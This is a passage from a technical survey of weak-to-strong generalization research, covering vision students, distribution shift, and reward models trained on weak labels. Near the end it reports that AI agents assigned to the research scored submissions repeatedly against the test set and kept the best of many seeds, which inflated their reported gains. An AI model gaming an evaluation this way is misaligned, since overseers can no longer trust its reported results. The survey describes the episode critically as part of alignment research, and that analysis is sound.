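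Guo and colleagues also tested FitNet, a method that makes the student match the supervisor's internal features as well as its answers. For ShuffleNet-V1 and ResNet32×4 without true labels, the student reached 75.74%, a PGR of only 0.45. This fits the theory that a student gains by failing to copy its supervisor, since FitNet makes the copying more thorough and the student ends up closer to the supervisor's level. The low score may have other causes, since matching features across two quite different architectures is difficult.

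The CIFAR-100 figures may also be unreliable because the supervisor may have labeled its own training images. Burns and colleagues always had the supervisor label data it had not trained on. Guo and colleagues describe no such split and follow the standard distillation setup, in which both networks use the same training images. A network is usually far more accurate on its training images than on new ones because it has partly memorised them. If the supervisor labeled its own training set, its weak labels were more accurate than the 72.40% test score suggests, and some ground truth reached the student through them, which would inflate PGR by an unknown amount.

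### Students trained from scratch

In *Vision Superalignment*, the CIFAR-100 students started from random weights and trained for 240 epochs on CIFAR-100. The title refers to foundation models, which the paper defines as networks pretrained on ImageNet, so these students do not qualify.

Elicitation therefore can't explain the results in the first five rows of the table, because those students started with random weights and had no latent ability to elicit. Their advantage was a better architecture than the supervisor's. They could find patterns in the pictures that explain most of the weak labels, but they failed to fit some of the mistakes that don't follow any pattern they could learn. Medvedev and colleagues proved that this can happen in networks whose first layer is random.

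Vision researchers had seen student models outperform their teachers years before anyone called it weak-to-strong generalization. In 2018, Furlanello and colleagues studied born-again networks, in which a network trains a new network with the same architecture, and the new one can outperform it. In 2020, Xie and colleagues introduced Noisy Student, in which a classifier labels many unlabeled photographs. A student at least as large as the classifier trains on these and on the original labeled data, with noise added to make its task harder. The student then becomes the teacher for another round.

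Burns and colleagues knew of both and noted that, unlike in their own experiment, the student in the older work starts from random weights and has access to true labels. They also wanted to study a much wider gap between supervisor and student, which they compared to a third-grader teaching a twelfth-grader. By these criteria, the CIFAR-100 runs with true labels belong with the older work. In the runs without true labels, the student learns only from the supervisor's labels, as in the 2023 experiment, but starts from random weights, as in the 2018 work.

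Only the two ViT-B students in the table had been pretrained. Guo and colleagues used a vision transformer that had learned by filling in hidden patches of ImageNet photographs, again without labels. With plain distillation, these students recovered 62% of the gap on ImageNet and 53% on iNaturalist. They support the AlexNet result with a second pretraining method and with the whole network finetuned, whereas Burns and colleagues trained only a linear layer. The question about reused training images applies to them too. The paper reports their scores as single figures, not as averages of three runs like the CIFAR-100 scores, so the 0.19-point difference between the adaptive loss and plain distillation on ImageNet is weak evidence that one method is better.

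The remaining tests add little evidence about supervision, because they also compare the student with a version of itself trained on the given labels. With deliberately corrupted labels, the adaptive loss did not change top-1 accuracy on CIFAR-10 and raised it by at most 0.81 points on CIFAR-100.

### CLIP and other vision-language models

Some recent vision papers use "weak-to-strong" to describe saving money or time with a weak model, rather than using it as a supervisor. To avoid the cost of finetuning each new model, Park, Song and colleagues reuse what an earlier, weaker model learned when it was adapted to a task (*Transferable Model-agnostic Vision-Language Model Adaptation for Efficient Weak-to-Strong Generalization*). *Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation* uses a weak model to speed up early training, and reports that an object detector needed 1.7 times fewer epochs. Good labels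 may be plentiful in both cases.

Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025) study weak supervision with CLIP as the student in *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*. OpenAI trained CLIP on images from the web and their captions. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and pretraining brings an image's vector close to the vector of its caption. It can therefore classify images without further training, by comparing an image's vector with the vectors of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picking the nearest.

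As a student, CLIP is almost the opposite of DINO, because its pretraining data contains many pictures of everyday objects paired with their names. Pretraining leakage is therefore about as strong here as it can be.

The main dataset was DomainNet, which has images of the same 345 categories in six styles, including clip art, infographics, photographs and doodles from the game *Quick, Draw!*. Li and colleagues used ordinary image classifiers as supervisors. They trained the classifiers on one part of each style and had them label images from another part, so the weak labels were predictions on images the classifiers had not been trained on.

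With the simplest training method, a linear probe and an ordinary cross-entropy loss, CLIP scored below its supervisor in five of the six styles and above it only on sketches. Distillation on soft labels did better, averaging 61.1% over the six styles, compared with 58.5% for the supervisors and 66.5% for the ceiling, a PGR of about 0.32. On photographs, the supervisor scored 85.10% and the ceiling 85.34%, so there was practically no gap to recover.

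On OfficeHome, however, a smaller dataset with four styles, the same simple probe beat its supervisor every time, and the PGR calculated from the averages is about 0.44. The probe also beat all five supervisors in a separate test on clip art, though it beat the most accurate one by only 0.03 points. A narrow gap between supervisor and ceiling seems to explain only part of the probe's failure on DomainNet, because the probe also fell short on infographics, where the gap was 19 points.

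The original confidence loss could leave a student well below its supervisor. A probe trained with it scored 18.37% on infographics, compared with the supervisor's 31.71%, and 30.59% on doodles, compared with 46.70%. Even the ceiling model is right only about half the time in these two styles, so rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions reinforces many mistakes as well as correct answers. Burns and colleagues had also designed the loss for binary classification, whereas DomainNet has 345 categories.

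Evidence on the adaptive loss of Guo and colleagues is mixed. With linear probes on DomainNet, it averaged 60.7%, against 61.1% for plain distillation, and the two tied when Li and colleagues tuned CLIP's text prompt instead. On OfficeHome, it beat plain distillation in all four styles under both kinds of training, by more than two points on average.

Li and colleagues' own method, class prototype learning, did best almost everywhere. It works in four steps.

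1. CLIP's text network turns "a photo of a …", completed with each category's name, into a vector. These vectors are the starting prototypes, one per category.
2. CLIP's image network, which stays frozen, turns each training picture into a vector.
3. The similarity between the picture and each prototype gives the student's probabilities for the categories.
4. Training moves the prototypes, and nothing else, until these probabilities come closer to the supervisor's.

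The average on DomainNet was 64.7%, for a PGR of about 0.78. However, step 1 produces a working classifier before the supervisor labels any pictures. The results table has no row for this initial classifier, so we can't tell how much of the 0.78 came from weak supervision and how much from CLIP itself.

Some of the figures suggest that CLIP contributed a lot to the results. The method's largest advantage came on infographics, where the supervisor was weakest and the student reached 46.14%. On doodles, which Li and colleagues describe as unlike CLIP's training data, the method did slightly worse than plain distillation. One would expect this pattern if most of the gain came from the starting prototypes.

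The test with five supervisors on clip art supports the same conclusion. The supervisors' accuracy ranged from 51.33% to 69.47%, but the students trained with prototypes all scored between 71.84% and 72.47%. With plain distillation on a linear probe, which starts with no information about category names, the students' scores ranged from 65.89% to 71.53% and rose with the supervisor's accuracy.

However, prompt tuning also uses CLIP's text network and the category names, and it did no better than the linear probe on DomainNet. Knowledge of the names is therefore not enough, and something in how the prototypes are trained must protect that knowledge from the weak labels. An accuracy figure for CLIP before training would do much to settle this.

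If the interpretation is right, a supervisor that is wrong half the time can be good enough to get a capable model to do a task it has already learned, which is a fairly pure case of elicitation. But CLIP learned the task from captions that people had written for pictures, and people can't write such captions for abilities they don't have. The DINO students are better evidence of whether weak supervision could elicit those abilities, even though their PGR was lower.

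Each style in DomainNet was a separate task, so the supervisor and student always worked on the same kind of picture. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that when they work on different kinds, naive training often leaves the student worse than its supervisors.

Accuracy on clean test pictures also doesn't show whether a model is robust to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to a picture designed to make the model misclassify it. This robustness matters for safety. In *Robust SuperAlignment*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that standard weak-to-strong training of vision-language models passes on knowledge about clean pictures but typically fails to make the student robust to such attacks. A student could therefore have a PGR close to 1 on an ordinary test set and still misclassify many pictures altered in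 this way.

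## Supervisors trained on different data from the student's

In the text experiments of 2023, the supervisor labeled examples much like those in its own training data. A human supervising a more capable system would often have to judge unfamiliar cases. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who is used to one kind of scan and misreads images from a different machine.

Suppose a small classifier learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which nearly every cow stands in a pasture and nearly every camel in a desert. The background is a spurious correlation, because it usually matches the right answer in these photographs but doesn't determine it. If the classifier then labels photographs from dry countries, where many cows stand on sand, it faces a distribution shift, meaning that the new data differ systematically from its training data. It may mistake most of these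 cows for camels. A student trained on the classifier's labels can easily learn to rely on the background too and copy its supervisor's errors.

### AlexNet on damaged photographs

Jeon and colleagues kept the three training runs of the original design, but they trained the supervisor on data from one distribution and trained and tested the student on data from another. They trained the ceiling model on true labels from the student's distribution, so only the supervisor was used on data from a distribution it hadn't been trained on.

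They began with ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photographs damaged in 19 ways, for example by noise, blur or fog. AlexNet had learned from undamaged photographs and now labeled damaged ones for a linear classifier on top of a frozen DINO ResNet-50. Some of the results, averaged over five random splits of the data:

| Damage | Supervisor | Ceiling | PGR, naive finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 64.0% | 74.0% |
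| Changed colour saturation | 45.7% | 59.7% | 44.4% |
| Elastic distortion | 40.2% | 52.6% | 19.6% |
| JPEG compression | 37.7% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Changed contrast | 9.2% | 52.0% | 2.7% |
| Impulse noise | 4.2% | 37.1% | −1.8% |
| Glass blur | 10.7% | 30.9% | −9.0% |

The student scored below its supervisor on six of the 19 kinds of damage. When Jeon and colleagues reset AlexNet's classification head and trained it again, PGR was negative on 14. The paper's headline figure of 11 comes from averaging the two set-ups. Students never fell more than two points below their supervisors, but they made almost no use of features that could have supported much higher scores. On photographs with impulse noise, for example, the ceiling model reached 37% and the student stayed below 4%.

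Unfamiliar data may not be the whole cause. PGR mostly fell along with the supervisor's accuracy, and in the runs shown above it was below 6% for every kind of damage that left AlexNet right less than 30% of the time. Lang and colleagues' argument about neighbouring examples requires a supervisor that is right more than half the time, so a very inaccurate supervisor might fail on familiar data too. Jeon and colleagues did not include an equally inaccurate supervisor trained on damaged photographs, which would have separated the two explanations.

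### How RAVEN combines several supervisors

Supervisors that differ only in their random seed score about the same on familiar data but can differ widely on unfamiliar data. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, the standard deviation of their accuracy was 6.6 points. A student would usually do better learning from the best supervisor, but identifying it normally requires true labels. Jeon and colleagues propose RAVEN (Robust AdaptiVe wEightiNg), a method intended to identify the best supervisor without those labels.

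1. Train several weak supervisors, usually three, on the same data with different random seeds.
2. Have all of them label the student's training data, and pick out the easy examples, on which they all agree.
3. Train the student on the easy examples only, with equal weight for every supervisor. This phase takes between 10% and 50% of training.
4. Switch to all the examples. Each weak label is now a weighted average of the supervisors' soft predictions, with one weight θ per supervisor.
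5. After each batch, adjust both the student and the weights to reduce the cross-entropy between them, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

With three supervisors and the student held fixed, the loss is

$$L = \theta_1 C_1 + \theta_2 C_2 + \theta_3 C_3$$

where C_i is the average cross-entropy between supervisor i's labels and the student's predictions. If the three values are 0.9, 1.1 and 1.6, moving weight from the third supervisor to the first lowers the loss. The weight therefore moves towards the supervisor that the student agrees with most.

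RAVEN treats a supervisor's agreement with the student as a proxy for accuracy, and the easy examples are meant to make that proxy reliable. Without them, an untrained student could favour whichever supervisor happens to resemble its random starting point. But the supervisors may agree on a wrong answer, and RAVEN doesn't protect against errors they all share. The paper's theoretical explanation assumes that the supervisors' combined prediction usually matches the best supervisor's. In most runs, the most accurate supervisor ended up with the largest weight.

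### New cameras, hospitals and years

Jeon and colleagues also tested shifts that occur in practice. They used wildlife photographs from camera traps (iWildCam), tissue slides that may contain cancer (Camelyon17) and satellite images (FMoW). The supervisors, all AlexNets, trained on images from some camera locations, hospitals or years and labeled images from others. The student was a linear classifier on a frozen DINO ViT-B/8. These are averages over ten runs, and both ensemble methods used three supervisors:

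| Dataset | Supervisor | Ceiling | PGR, naive | PGR, equal weights | PGR, RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 43.8% | 94.8% | 4.2% | 9.7% | 16.3% |
| Camelyon17 | 66.9% | 97.9% | 2.5% | 17.1% | 21.5% |
| FMoW | 26.2% | 59.7% | −1.3% | 4.3% | 10.1% |
| ImageNet, no shift | 54.9% | 74.5% | 61.0% | 62.0% | 66.3% |

PGR is lower under shift partly because the gap between supervisor and ceiling is wider, at 51 points on iWildCam compared with 20 on ImageNet. But the naive student also gained less, 3 points on iWildCam and 1 on Camelyon17 compared with 12 on ImageNet. On FMoW it lost half a point, which is small compared with the variation between runs. Naive finetuning failed more clearly when seven supervisors each learned from different camera locations in iWildCam. The supervisors averaged 53.8% and their naive students 48.4%.

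Across the three shifted datasets, average PGR was 1.8% with naive finetuning, 10.4% with equal weights and 16.1% with RAVEN. Most of the improvement therefore came from using three supervisors, and the rest from weighting them well. The paper's 55% improvement for images is the relative increase from 10.4% to 16.1%, which is about two points of accuracy. These PGRs are also measured from the average accuracy of single supervisors. The three supervisors together may already be more accurate than that even without a student, but the paper doesn't report their joint accuracy.

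RAVEN's weighting does seem to work, however. When Jeon and colleagues used true labels to find the best of the three supervisors and trained a student on that supervisor's labels alone, average PGR was 15.0%, slightly lower than RAVEN's. Methods designed for familiar data helped much less. Average PGR was 2.8% with the confidence loss, 2.4% with the adaptive loss from *Vision Superalignment* and 6.7% with bootstrapping.

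### Reviews, medical exams and preferences

For text, Jeon and colleagues trained supervisors on Amazon reviews by some customers and had them label reviews by others. They also trained supervisors on Indian medical exam questions and had them label American ones, and they tested two shifts between sets of human preferences. RAVEN used three supervisors throughout.

| Shift | Supervisor and student | Supervisor | Ceiling | PGR, naive | PGR, RAVEN |
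|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New reviewers | Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2% | 72.2% | 10.9% | 74.6% |
| New reviewers | Qwen2.5 0.5B, Qwen2.5 7B | 66.3% | 70.8% | 30.4% | 85.9% |
| New reviewers | Qwen2.5 0.5B, Qwen2.5 14B | 66.3% | 75.7% | 49.7% | 53.6% |
| Indian to US exams | Qwen2.5 0.5B, Meditron 7B | 25.7% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 42.6% |
| Indian to US exams | Qwen2.5 0.5B, Meditron 70B | 25.7% | 36.4% | 17.5% | 19.0% |
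| Helpful to harmless | Qwen2.5 0.5B, Qwen2.5 7B | 59.8% | 67.0% | 21.8% | 58.9% |
| Summaries to human-like chat | Qwen2.5 0.5B, Qwen2.5 7B | 57.5% | 83.0% | 40.6% | 50.5% |

Naive students beat their supervisors in every row. These shifts may be milder than the ones on images, since the Llama supervisor's score fell only from 69.7% on familiar reviewers to 68.2% on new ones. But naive PGR on reviews fell from 31% to 11% for the Llama pair and from 53% to 30% for the smaller Qwen pair, even though the shifted runs had more training examples.

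RAVEN's highest PGRs are measured over narrow gaps. Its PGR of 85.9% is a gain of 3.8 points out of a possible 4.4. With Meditron 7B, the gap on the exam questions is only 1.9 points, and if the questions have four options, random guessing would score about as well as the supervisor.

The last two rows of the table give win rates, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the model's response to a reference response. For the shift from helpful to harmless, the supervisors learned from comparisons about helpfulness and then chose between responses in a dataset about harmlessness. The student trained on their choices with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a language model more likely to give preferred responses and less likely to give rejected ones. RAVEN needs a modified DPO loss because its weights don't appear in the ordinary one. The modified loss multiplies each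 response's term by the supervisors' combined probability that the response is better, such as 0.7 for one and 0.3 for the other.

Naive PGR on harmlessness was 21.8% with this shift and 23.3% without it, but the shifted runs used three times as many training examples, so the small difference doesn't show that the shift did almost no harm. The paper also reports the same supervisor score, 59.82%, for both cases, although the supervisors had trained on different data. At least one of the PGRs was therefore probably not measured against the student's own supervisors.

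Jeon and colleagues also averaged PGR over their classification tasks for eight other pairs of models. With ResNet18 supervising DINO ViT-S/8, the average was 20.2% with naive finetuning, 29.2% with three equally weighted supervisors and 31.5% with RAVEN. With GPT-2 supervising Qwen2.5 7B, it was 29.5% with naive finetuning and 29.8% with RAVEN. RAVEN had the highest average for all eight pairs, but it never led the next best method by more than 4.3 percentage points.

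### When the background misleads the supervisor

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies a narrower kind of shift, in which only the share of unusual examples changes. In the cow and camel example, these are cows in deserts and camels in pastures. Their share is η_ℓ in the supervisor's training data and η_u in the student's.

The theory covers linear models on fixed features, where the supervisor's features mix up the animal and its background more than the student's do. In the simplest case, the two models represent the background in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of data. On a test set with equal numbers of usual and unusual examples, their errors are then proportional to

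$$\text{supervisor: } p + s\,(0.5-\eta_\ell)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{student: } 1 + s\,(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2$$

Here p is at least 2 and grows with the number of background features the supervisor uses, and s measures how sharply those features separate usual from unusual examples.

If p is 2, s is 20 and 5% of the supervisor's examples are unusual, the supervisor's error is 6.05. The student's error is 1 if 5% of its examples are unusual too, but 5.05 if half of them are. The student therefore does worse with balanced data than with data as imbalanced as the supervisor's. This is probably because the supervisor labels unusual examples badly, so a student that sees more of them has more errors to learn. The student can also do worse than its supervisor. If 40% of the supervisor's examples and 10% of the student's are unusual, the supervisor's error is 2.2 and the student's is 2.8.

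Liu and colleagues tested this on four image datasets. In Waterbirds, for example, 95% of the original training images show water birds against water or land birds against land. The researchers formed ten pairs from five pretrained image models and trained only the classification heads. When the supervisor was trained on the original, unbalanced data and the student's data were equally unbalanced, the student gained on average on all four datasets. As the student's data became more balanced, this gain shrank in 32 of the 40 combinations of dataset and model pair. When the supervisor was trained on balanced data, making the student's data more balanced increased the gain in 36 of the 40.

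The proposed remedy, Enhanced-W2S, retrains the student after ordinary weak-to-strong training.

1. Keep only the examples on which the student is most confident.
2. Train the student again on the weak labels of these examples, using a loss that penalises strong disagreement less than cross-entropy does:

$$L = \frac{1-P^{\,q}}{q}$$

P is the probability that the student gives to the weak label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. If P is 0.01, the penalty is 4.6 with cross-entropy but only 1.4 with this loss at q = 0.7. When a confident student disagrees with a wrong label, this loss therefore pushes it less strongly toward that label.

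Enhanced-W2S improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons with naive training. The average relative improvement was 4% to 12%, depending on the dataset. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the student's worst group of images rose by a relative 21%. Liu and colleagues also tested the method with each part removed. With a biased supervisor and balanced student data, accuracy fell by 2.7 to 5.1 points when they left out the selection of confident examples, but by at most 1 point when they went back to cross-entropy. Almost all the confident examples were typical ones with correct weak labels, so selecting them made the student's data more like the supervisor's, which should help according to the theory.

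### A limit on the original finding

Both studies test supervisors on unfamiliar data, which the 2023 experiments did not. Burns and colleagues had warned that weak models' errors may differ in kind from those humans will make when supervising superhuman systems. Putting the supervisor on unfamiliar data changes the kind of error, although easy imitation and pretraining leakage remain separate problems.

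The DINO students can't have failed for lack of ability. DINO's pretraining used no labels, yet the ceiling models reached 95% on iWildCam and 98% on Camelyon17 with only a linear classifier on top. The features were good enough for the task, but the weak labels failed to elicit that ability. Jeon and colleagues' design could also show failure clearly because it included a ceiling run and a comparison without shift. Liu and colleagues report gains over the supervisor but no ceiling, so their results show when the gain shrinks but not how much of the possible gain the student missed.

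Ground truth may have influenced both studies. Jeon and colleagues set aside 10% of the shifted images to choose training settings, but don't specify whether they used true or weak labels to do so. Liu and colleagues let Enhanced-W2S keep at most 60% of the examples when the supervisor was biased and the student's data were balanced, but up to all of them in the reverse case. The method needs no labels for unusual examples, but setting these limits requires knowing whether the supervisor or the student's data is biased. Burns and colleagues described their setting as a debiasing problem in which the bias is unknown, and a human supervisor probably wouldn't know the bias either.

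The failures under shift don't contradict the original finding. On undamaged ImageNet photographs, Jeon and colleagues' naive students recovered 61% and 74% of the gap, so the effect was present until the supervisor's data changed. Students stopped gaining mostly where the supervisor had become very inaccurate. Unfamiliar data alone didn't prevent gains, since students still improved on new reviewers and new exam questions.

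Nobody knows which side of this boundary human supervision of a superhuman system would fall on. RAVEN could help if human supervisors make different mistakes, but people who lack the same knowledge may well make the same ones. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that supervisors that differ only in their random seeds may not reflect the diversity of human annotators.

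## Reward models

In RLHF, people compare a limited number of responses, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the assistant then trains against the reward model's scores. The reward model has to extend human judgement to responses that no human has looked at, which makes reward modelling the part of the 2023 experiments closest to how developers align assistants. Burns and colleagues hoped that weak supervision might one day produce superhuman reward models, which developers could use to align superhuman assistants.

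### Learning a score from pairs

A training example consists of a conversation x and two candidate responses, one of which a human rater chose. To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace the last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number r(x, y), the score of response y. The model scores the two responses separately. The difference between the scores then gives the predicted probability that a rater would choose the first response:

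$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. If the first response scores 1.2 and the second 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the predicted probability that the rater chose the first is 0.69. The loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37, if the rater did choose the first response, and −log 0.31, or 1.17, if the rater chose the second. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, not on either score alone.

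In the weak-to-strong version, a small reward model trained on raters' choices replaces the rater and supplies the probability that the first response is better. If that probability is 0.6, the student's loss is 0.6 × 0.37 + 0.4 × 1.17 = 0.69. The loss is lowest when the student's scores differ by 0.41, because σ(0.41) is 0.6. Training therefore narrows the student's margin from 0.8 towards 0.41, even if the student's higher confidence was justified.

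### The ChatGPT comparisons

Burns and colleagues used a proprietary mixture of the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The three training runs followed the same design as in the text classification experiments, with the raters' choices as ground truth. However, the student made only one pass through the weak labels, without early stopping.

With naive finetuning, students still beat their supervisors, but they usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size. This was a much smaller share than on text classification.

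Bootstrapping probably brought no improvement on preferences because PGR didn't fall as the difference in size between the weak and strong models grew. Passing supervision through intermediate models helps if small steps have a higher PGR than one large step, as they did in chess, but there is little to gain if PGR is about as low for small steps.

Students also overfitted to the weak labels. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of the single training pass. The student had seen no comparison twice, so it can't have been memorising individual labels. It was probably learning patterns in the supervisor's errors.

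Stopping each run at its most accurate point would typically have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points, to only around 15%. This suggests that late overfitting explains only a small part of the poor result. As in text classification, this is not a usable method, because finding the most accurate point requires ground truth.

Students often agreed with their supervisor on more pairs than it labeled correctly, so they must have copied some of its errors earlier in training. For example, if a supervisor is right on 65% of pairs and the student agrees with it on 85%, both must be wrong on at least 20% of all pairs. Larger students agreed with their supervisors less, as they did on the text tasks.

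### Generative finetuning

The most successful remedy was to prepare the student before training it on weak labels. Burns and colleagues suspected that a task is easier to elicit if it is salient to the model, meaning that the model already represents the relevant distinction prominently. Earlier research had found that a language model finetuned on online reviews comes to represent their sentiment prominently, even without sentiment labels. The team likewise finetuned the student on the comparison data without labels.

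1. Take every conversation with each of its candidate responses, and discard the information about which response the raters preferred.
2. Finetune the pretrained model to predict this text word by word, as in pretraining.
3. Turn the result into a reward model and train it on weak labels as before.

Generative finetuning also improves the ceiling model, which is later trained on the raters' choices, so a fair comparison has to use the ceiling model's score after finetuning. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 61% and the ceiling model 70%, PGR is 10%. If generative finetuning then raises the student to 63% and the ceiling model to 72%, PGR is 25%. Using the old ceiling of 70% would give 30% and exaggerate the benefit.

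In the actual experiment, PGR rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points, measured against the raised ceiling. When training was also stopped at the most accurate point, PGR reached about 30% to 40%, close to what students achieved on text and chess.

The text included the responses that raters ranked worst, so in principle it did not reveal their preferences. However, some of the responses may have come from humans or from models stronger than the student, and learning to imitate them could teach the student what good responses look like, much as pretraining leakage does. Burns and colleagues suggested ruling this out by collecting responses only from weaker models, but left that for later work. Without such a test, the gain could plausibly come from greater salience, better examples, or both.

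### Open models and public preferences

Outsiders can't repeat the ChatGPT experiment because the data are private. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, ran a similar one with open models on six public datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. Llama 3.2 1B supervised Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen3 1.7B supervised Qwen3 8B. These are accuracies for naive finetuning on new pairs from the same dataset, averaged over three runs:

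| Models | Dataset | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | HelpSteer3 | 74.03% | 75.74% | 79.34% | 32% |
| Llama | Anthropic Helpful | 69.47% | 72.60% | 72.64% | 99% |
| Llama | UltraFeedback | 74.94% | 76.68% | 77.31% | 73% |
| Llama | Anthropic Harmless | 70.02% | 73.11% | 72.54% | 123% |
| Llama | PKU-SafeRLHF | 85.92% | 90.83% | 89.28% | 146% |
| Llama | RAIL | 89.21% | 90.24% | 91.06% | 56% |
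| Qwen | HelpSteer3 | 75.74% | 72.68% | 79.23% | −88% |
| Qwen | Anthropic Helpful | 71.05% | 71.50% | 71.31% | 173% |
| Qwen | UltraFeedback | 76.97% | 76.56% | 77.43% | −89% |
| Qwen | Anthropic Harmless | 71.80% | 73.28% | 72.72% | 161% |
| Qwen | PKU-SafeRLHF | 87.97% | 88.79% | 88.05% | 1,025% |
| Qwen | RAIL | 89.31% | 88.80% | 91.98% | −19% |

The individual PGRs are nearly useless here because the gap between supervisor and ceiling can be tiny. For Qwen on PKU-SafeRLHF, it is 0.08 points, or one pair in a test set of 1,222. Averaging the gains and gaps before dividing is safer. The Llama students gained an average of 2.6 points out of a possible 3.1, a PGR of 84%. The Qwen students scored an average of 0.2 points below their supervisors, with a mean gap of 1.3.

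The Llama result doesn't refute the 10% found in 2023. The Llama student has only about eight times as many parameters as its supervisor, whereas the 2023 pairs covered a far wider range. The Llama models had also been trained as assistants, so the student could probably tell good responses from bad ones before it saw any weak labels.

The ceilings may also be too low, since five of the 12 students scored above their ceilings. Le and colleagues used the same settings for every run, including three passes through the data. That may have led the ceiling models to overfit the noisy human choices, while the students had softer labels. Tuning the ceiling runs separately would show whether the ceilings are too low.

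On these data, students trained with the confidence loss beat their supervisors by an average of 0.65 points, compared with 1.2 for naive finetuning. On HelpSteer3, early stopping raised the Llama student's gain from 1.7 to 2.5 points but left the Qwen student further below its supervisor.

Le and colleagues had more success with a method called ANCHOR. It keeps a frozen copy of the student from before training and adds a penalty for moving away from it:

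$$L = L_{\text{weak}} + \lambda \cdot D$$

L_weak is the ordinary loss on weak labels, D is the mean squared distance between the two copies' internal representations of the responses, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With ANCHOR, every student matched or beat its supervisor, and the average score was slightly above the ceiling. The best value of λ was the smallest of the three tested, so the student needs some freedom to adapt. On other preference datasets, weak supervision accounted for only about 1.2 points of the naive students' average shortfall of 6.4, and the rest would have occurred with true labels too.

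*DC-W2S* (2026) applies weak supervision to process reward models, which score the steps of a chain of reasoning instead of only the final answer. It focuses on biological reasoning and selects the most useful subsets of the noisy labels for training.

### What the AI agents found in preference data

The AI agents that Wen and colleagues assigned to study weak supervision achieved their PGR of 97% on chat preferences. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. Both trained on comparisons from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the final test also included RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. The best human-tuned method reached 23%, which is similar to the 2023 result on ChatGPT data.

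One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 78%, corrects the weak labels using the strong model's own judgement.

1. Ask the untrained strong model which response is better, with several prompts and with the responses in both orders. The sizes of its preferences, and how much they vary between prompts, indicate how far to trust it.
2. Estimate how often the supervisor errs on different kinds of pairs, such as those where it is unsure or where the strong model disagrees.
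3. Combine both sources with Bayes' rule to get a corrected probability for each pair.
4. Train the student on the corrected labels, then repeat the correction with the student's new predictions. The agents ran this loop twice.

Suppose the supervisor picks response A, but on pairs like this one it picks A 60% of the time when A is better and 40% of the time when B is better. If the strong model gives B a probability of 0.8, the weights are 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for B, so the corrected label gives B a probability of 0.73. If the strong model has no preference, the corrected label gives A a probability of 0.6, which depends only on the supervisor's choice and its accuracy on such pairs.

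This weakness helps explain why the trial on Claude Sonnet 4 produced no significant gain. The base model's preferences between the responses were too slight to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to elicit the model's knowledge, since they prompted it only for a one-letter answer, without any reasoning first.

Ground truth also influenced the choice of methods. Agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR each time, so the test set served as a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent trained with many random seeds, kept the best-scoring model and used it to train the next generation. The gap between the 23% from human tuning and the 97% from the agents therefore partly reflects how many attempts each side could make.

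Unlike a standard reward model, several of the agents' models also read both responses together, so their answer can depend on which response comes first. One method rewards the model for giving consistent answers when the order changes. A reward model that scores responses separately is always consistent, since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). Reinforcement learning usually needs a score for a single response, which a model that only compares pairs doesn't provide. Still, the experiment makes it unlikely that a PGR near 20% is a hard limit for preferences, at least with this pair of models.

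### Why preferences might be harder to elicit

Burns and colleagues left open why naive finetuning did so much worse on preferences than on text. An obvious suspect is noise, since human raters often disagree about which of two responses is better. Random errors in the test labels make every model look less accurate, but they don't by themselves lower PGR. If a share ε of test labels is flipped at random, a model with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of

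$$a' = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,a$$

If a fraction ε of the test labels is flipped at random, the measured accuracy gap between any two models is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the ratio of two such gaps, so this factor cancels. For example, with 20% of labels flipped, true accuracies of 70%, 72% and 90% for the supervisor, student and ceiling are measured as 62%, 63.2% and 74%, and PGR is 10% in both cases.

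A small performance gap alone also doesn't explain the 2023 result well. It should make PGR vary widely in both directions, as in the public data, but in 2023 PGR stayed near 10% across many pairs of models.

Systematic habits of the raters may matter more. Raters work from a company's instructions and may share preferences, for example about length or tone. A strong model trained on their choices can learn these habits, which raises the ceiling. A student can't infer them from general knowledge of what makes a response good, and its supervisor may have learned them only in part. Some of the gap would then come from habits the student never knew and so can't be elicited. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it would account for both a low PGR and the benefit of finetuning on responses from the same source.

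Low salience has somewhat better support, because generative finetuning and the agents' label correction both make more use of what the strong model already represents. On text tasks, Burns and colleagues found that finetuning on weak labels made the correct answers easier to recover with a linear probe. A probe trained on true labels reached 72% accuracy on the original model and 78% after weak-label finetuning, compared with 82% for full finetuning on true labels.

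Le and colleagues ran a similar probe on Llama students trained on HelpSteer3. The probe reached 71.1% after naive finetuning and 75.2% with ANCHOR, so the way a student learns from weak labels affects how accessible human preferences remain. They don't report probing the model before training, so it is unclear whether naive finetuning made preferences more or less accessible.

### From a reward model to a policy

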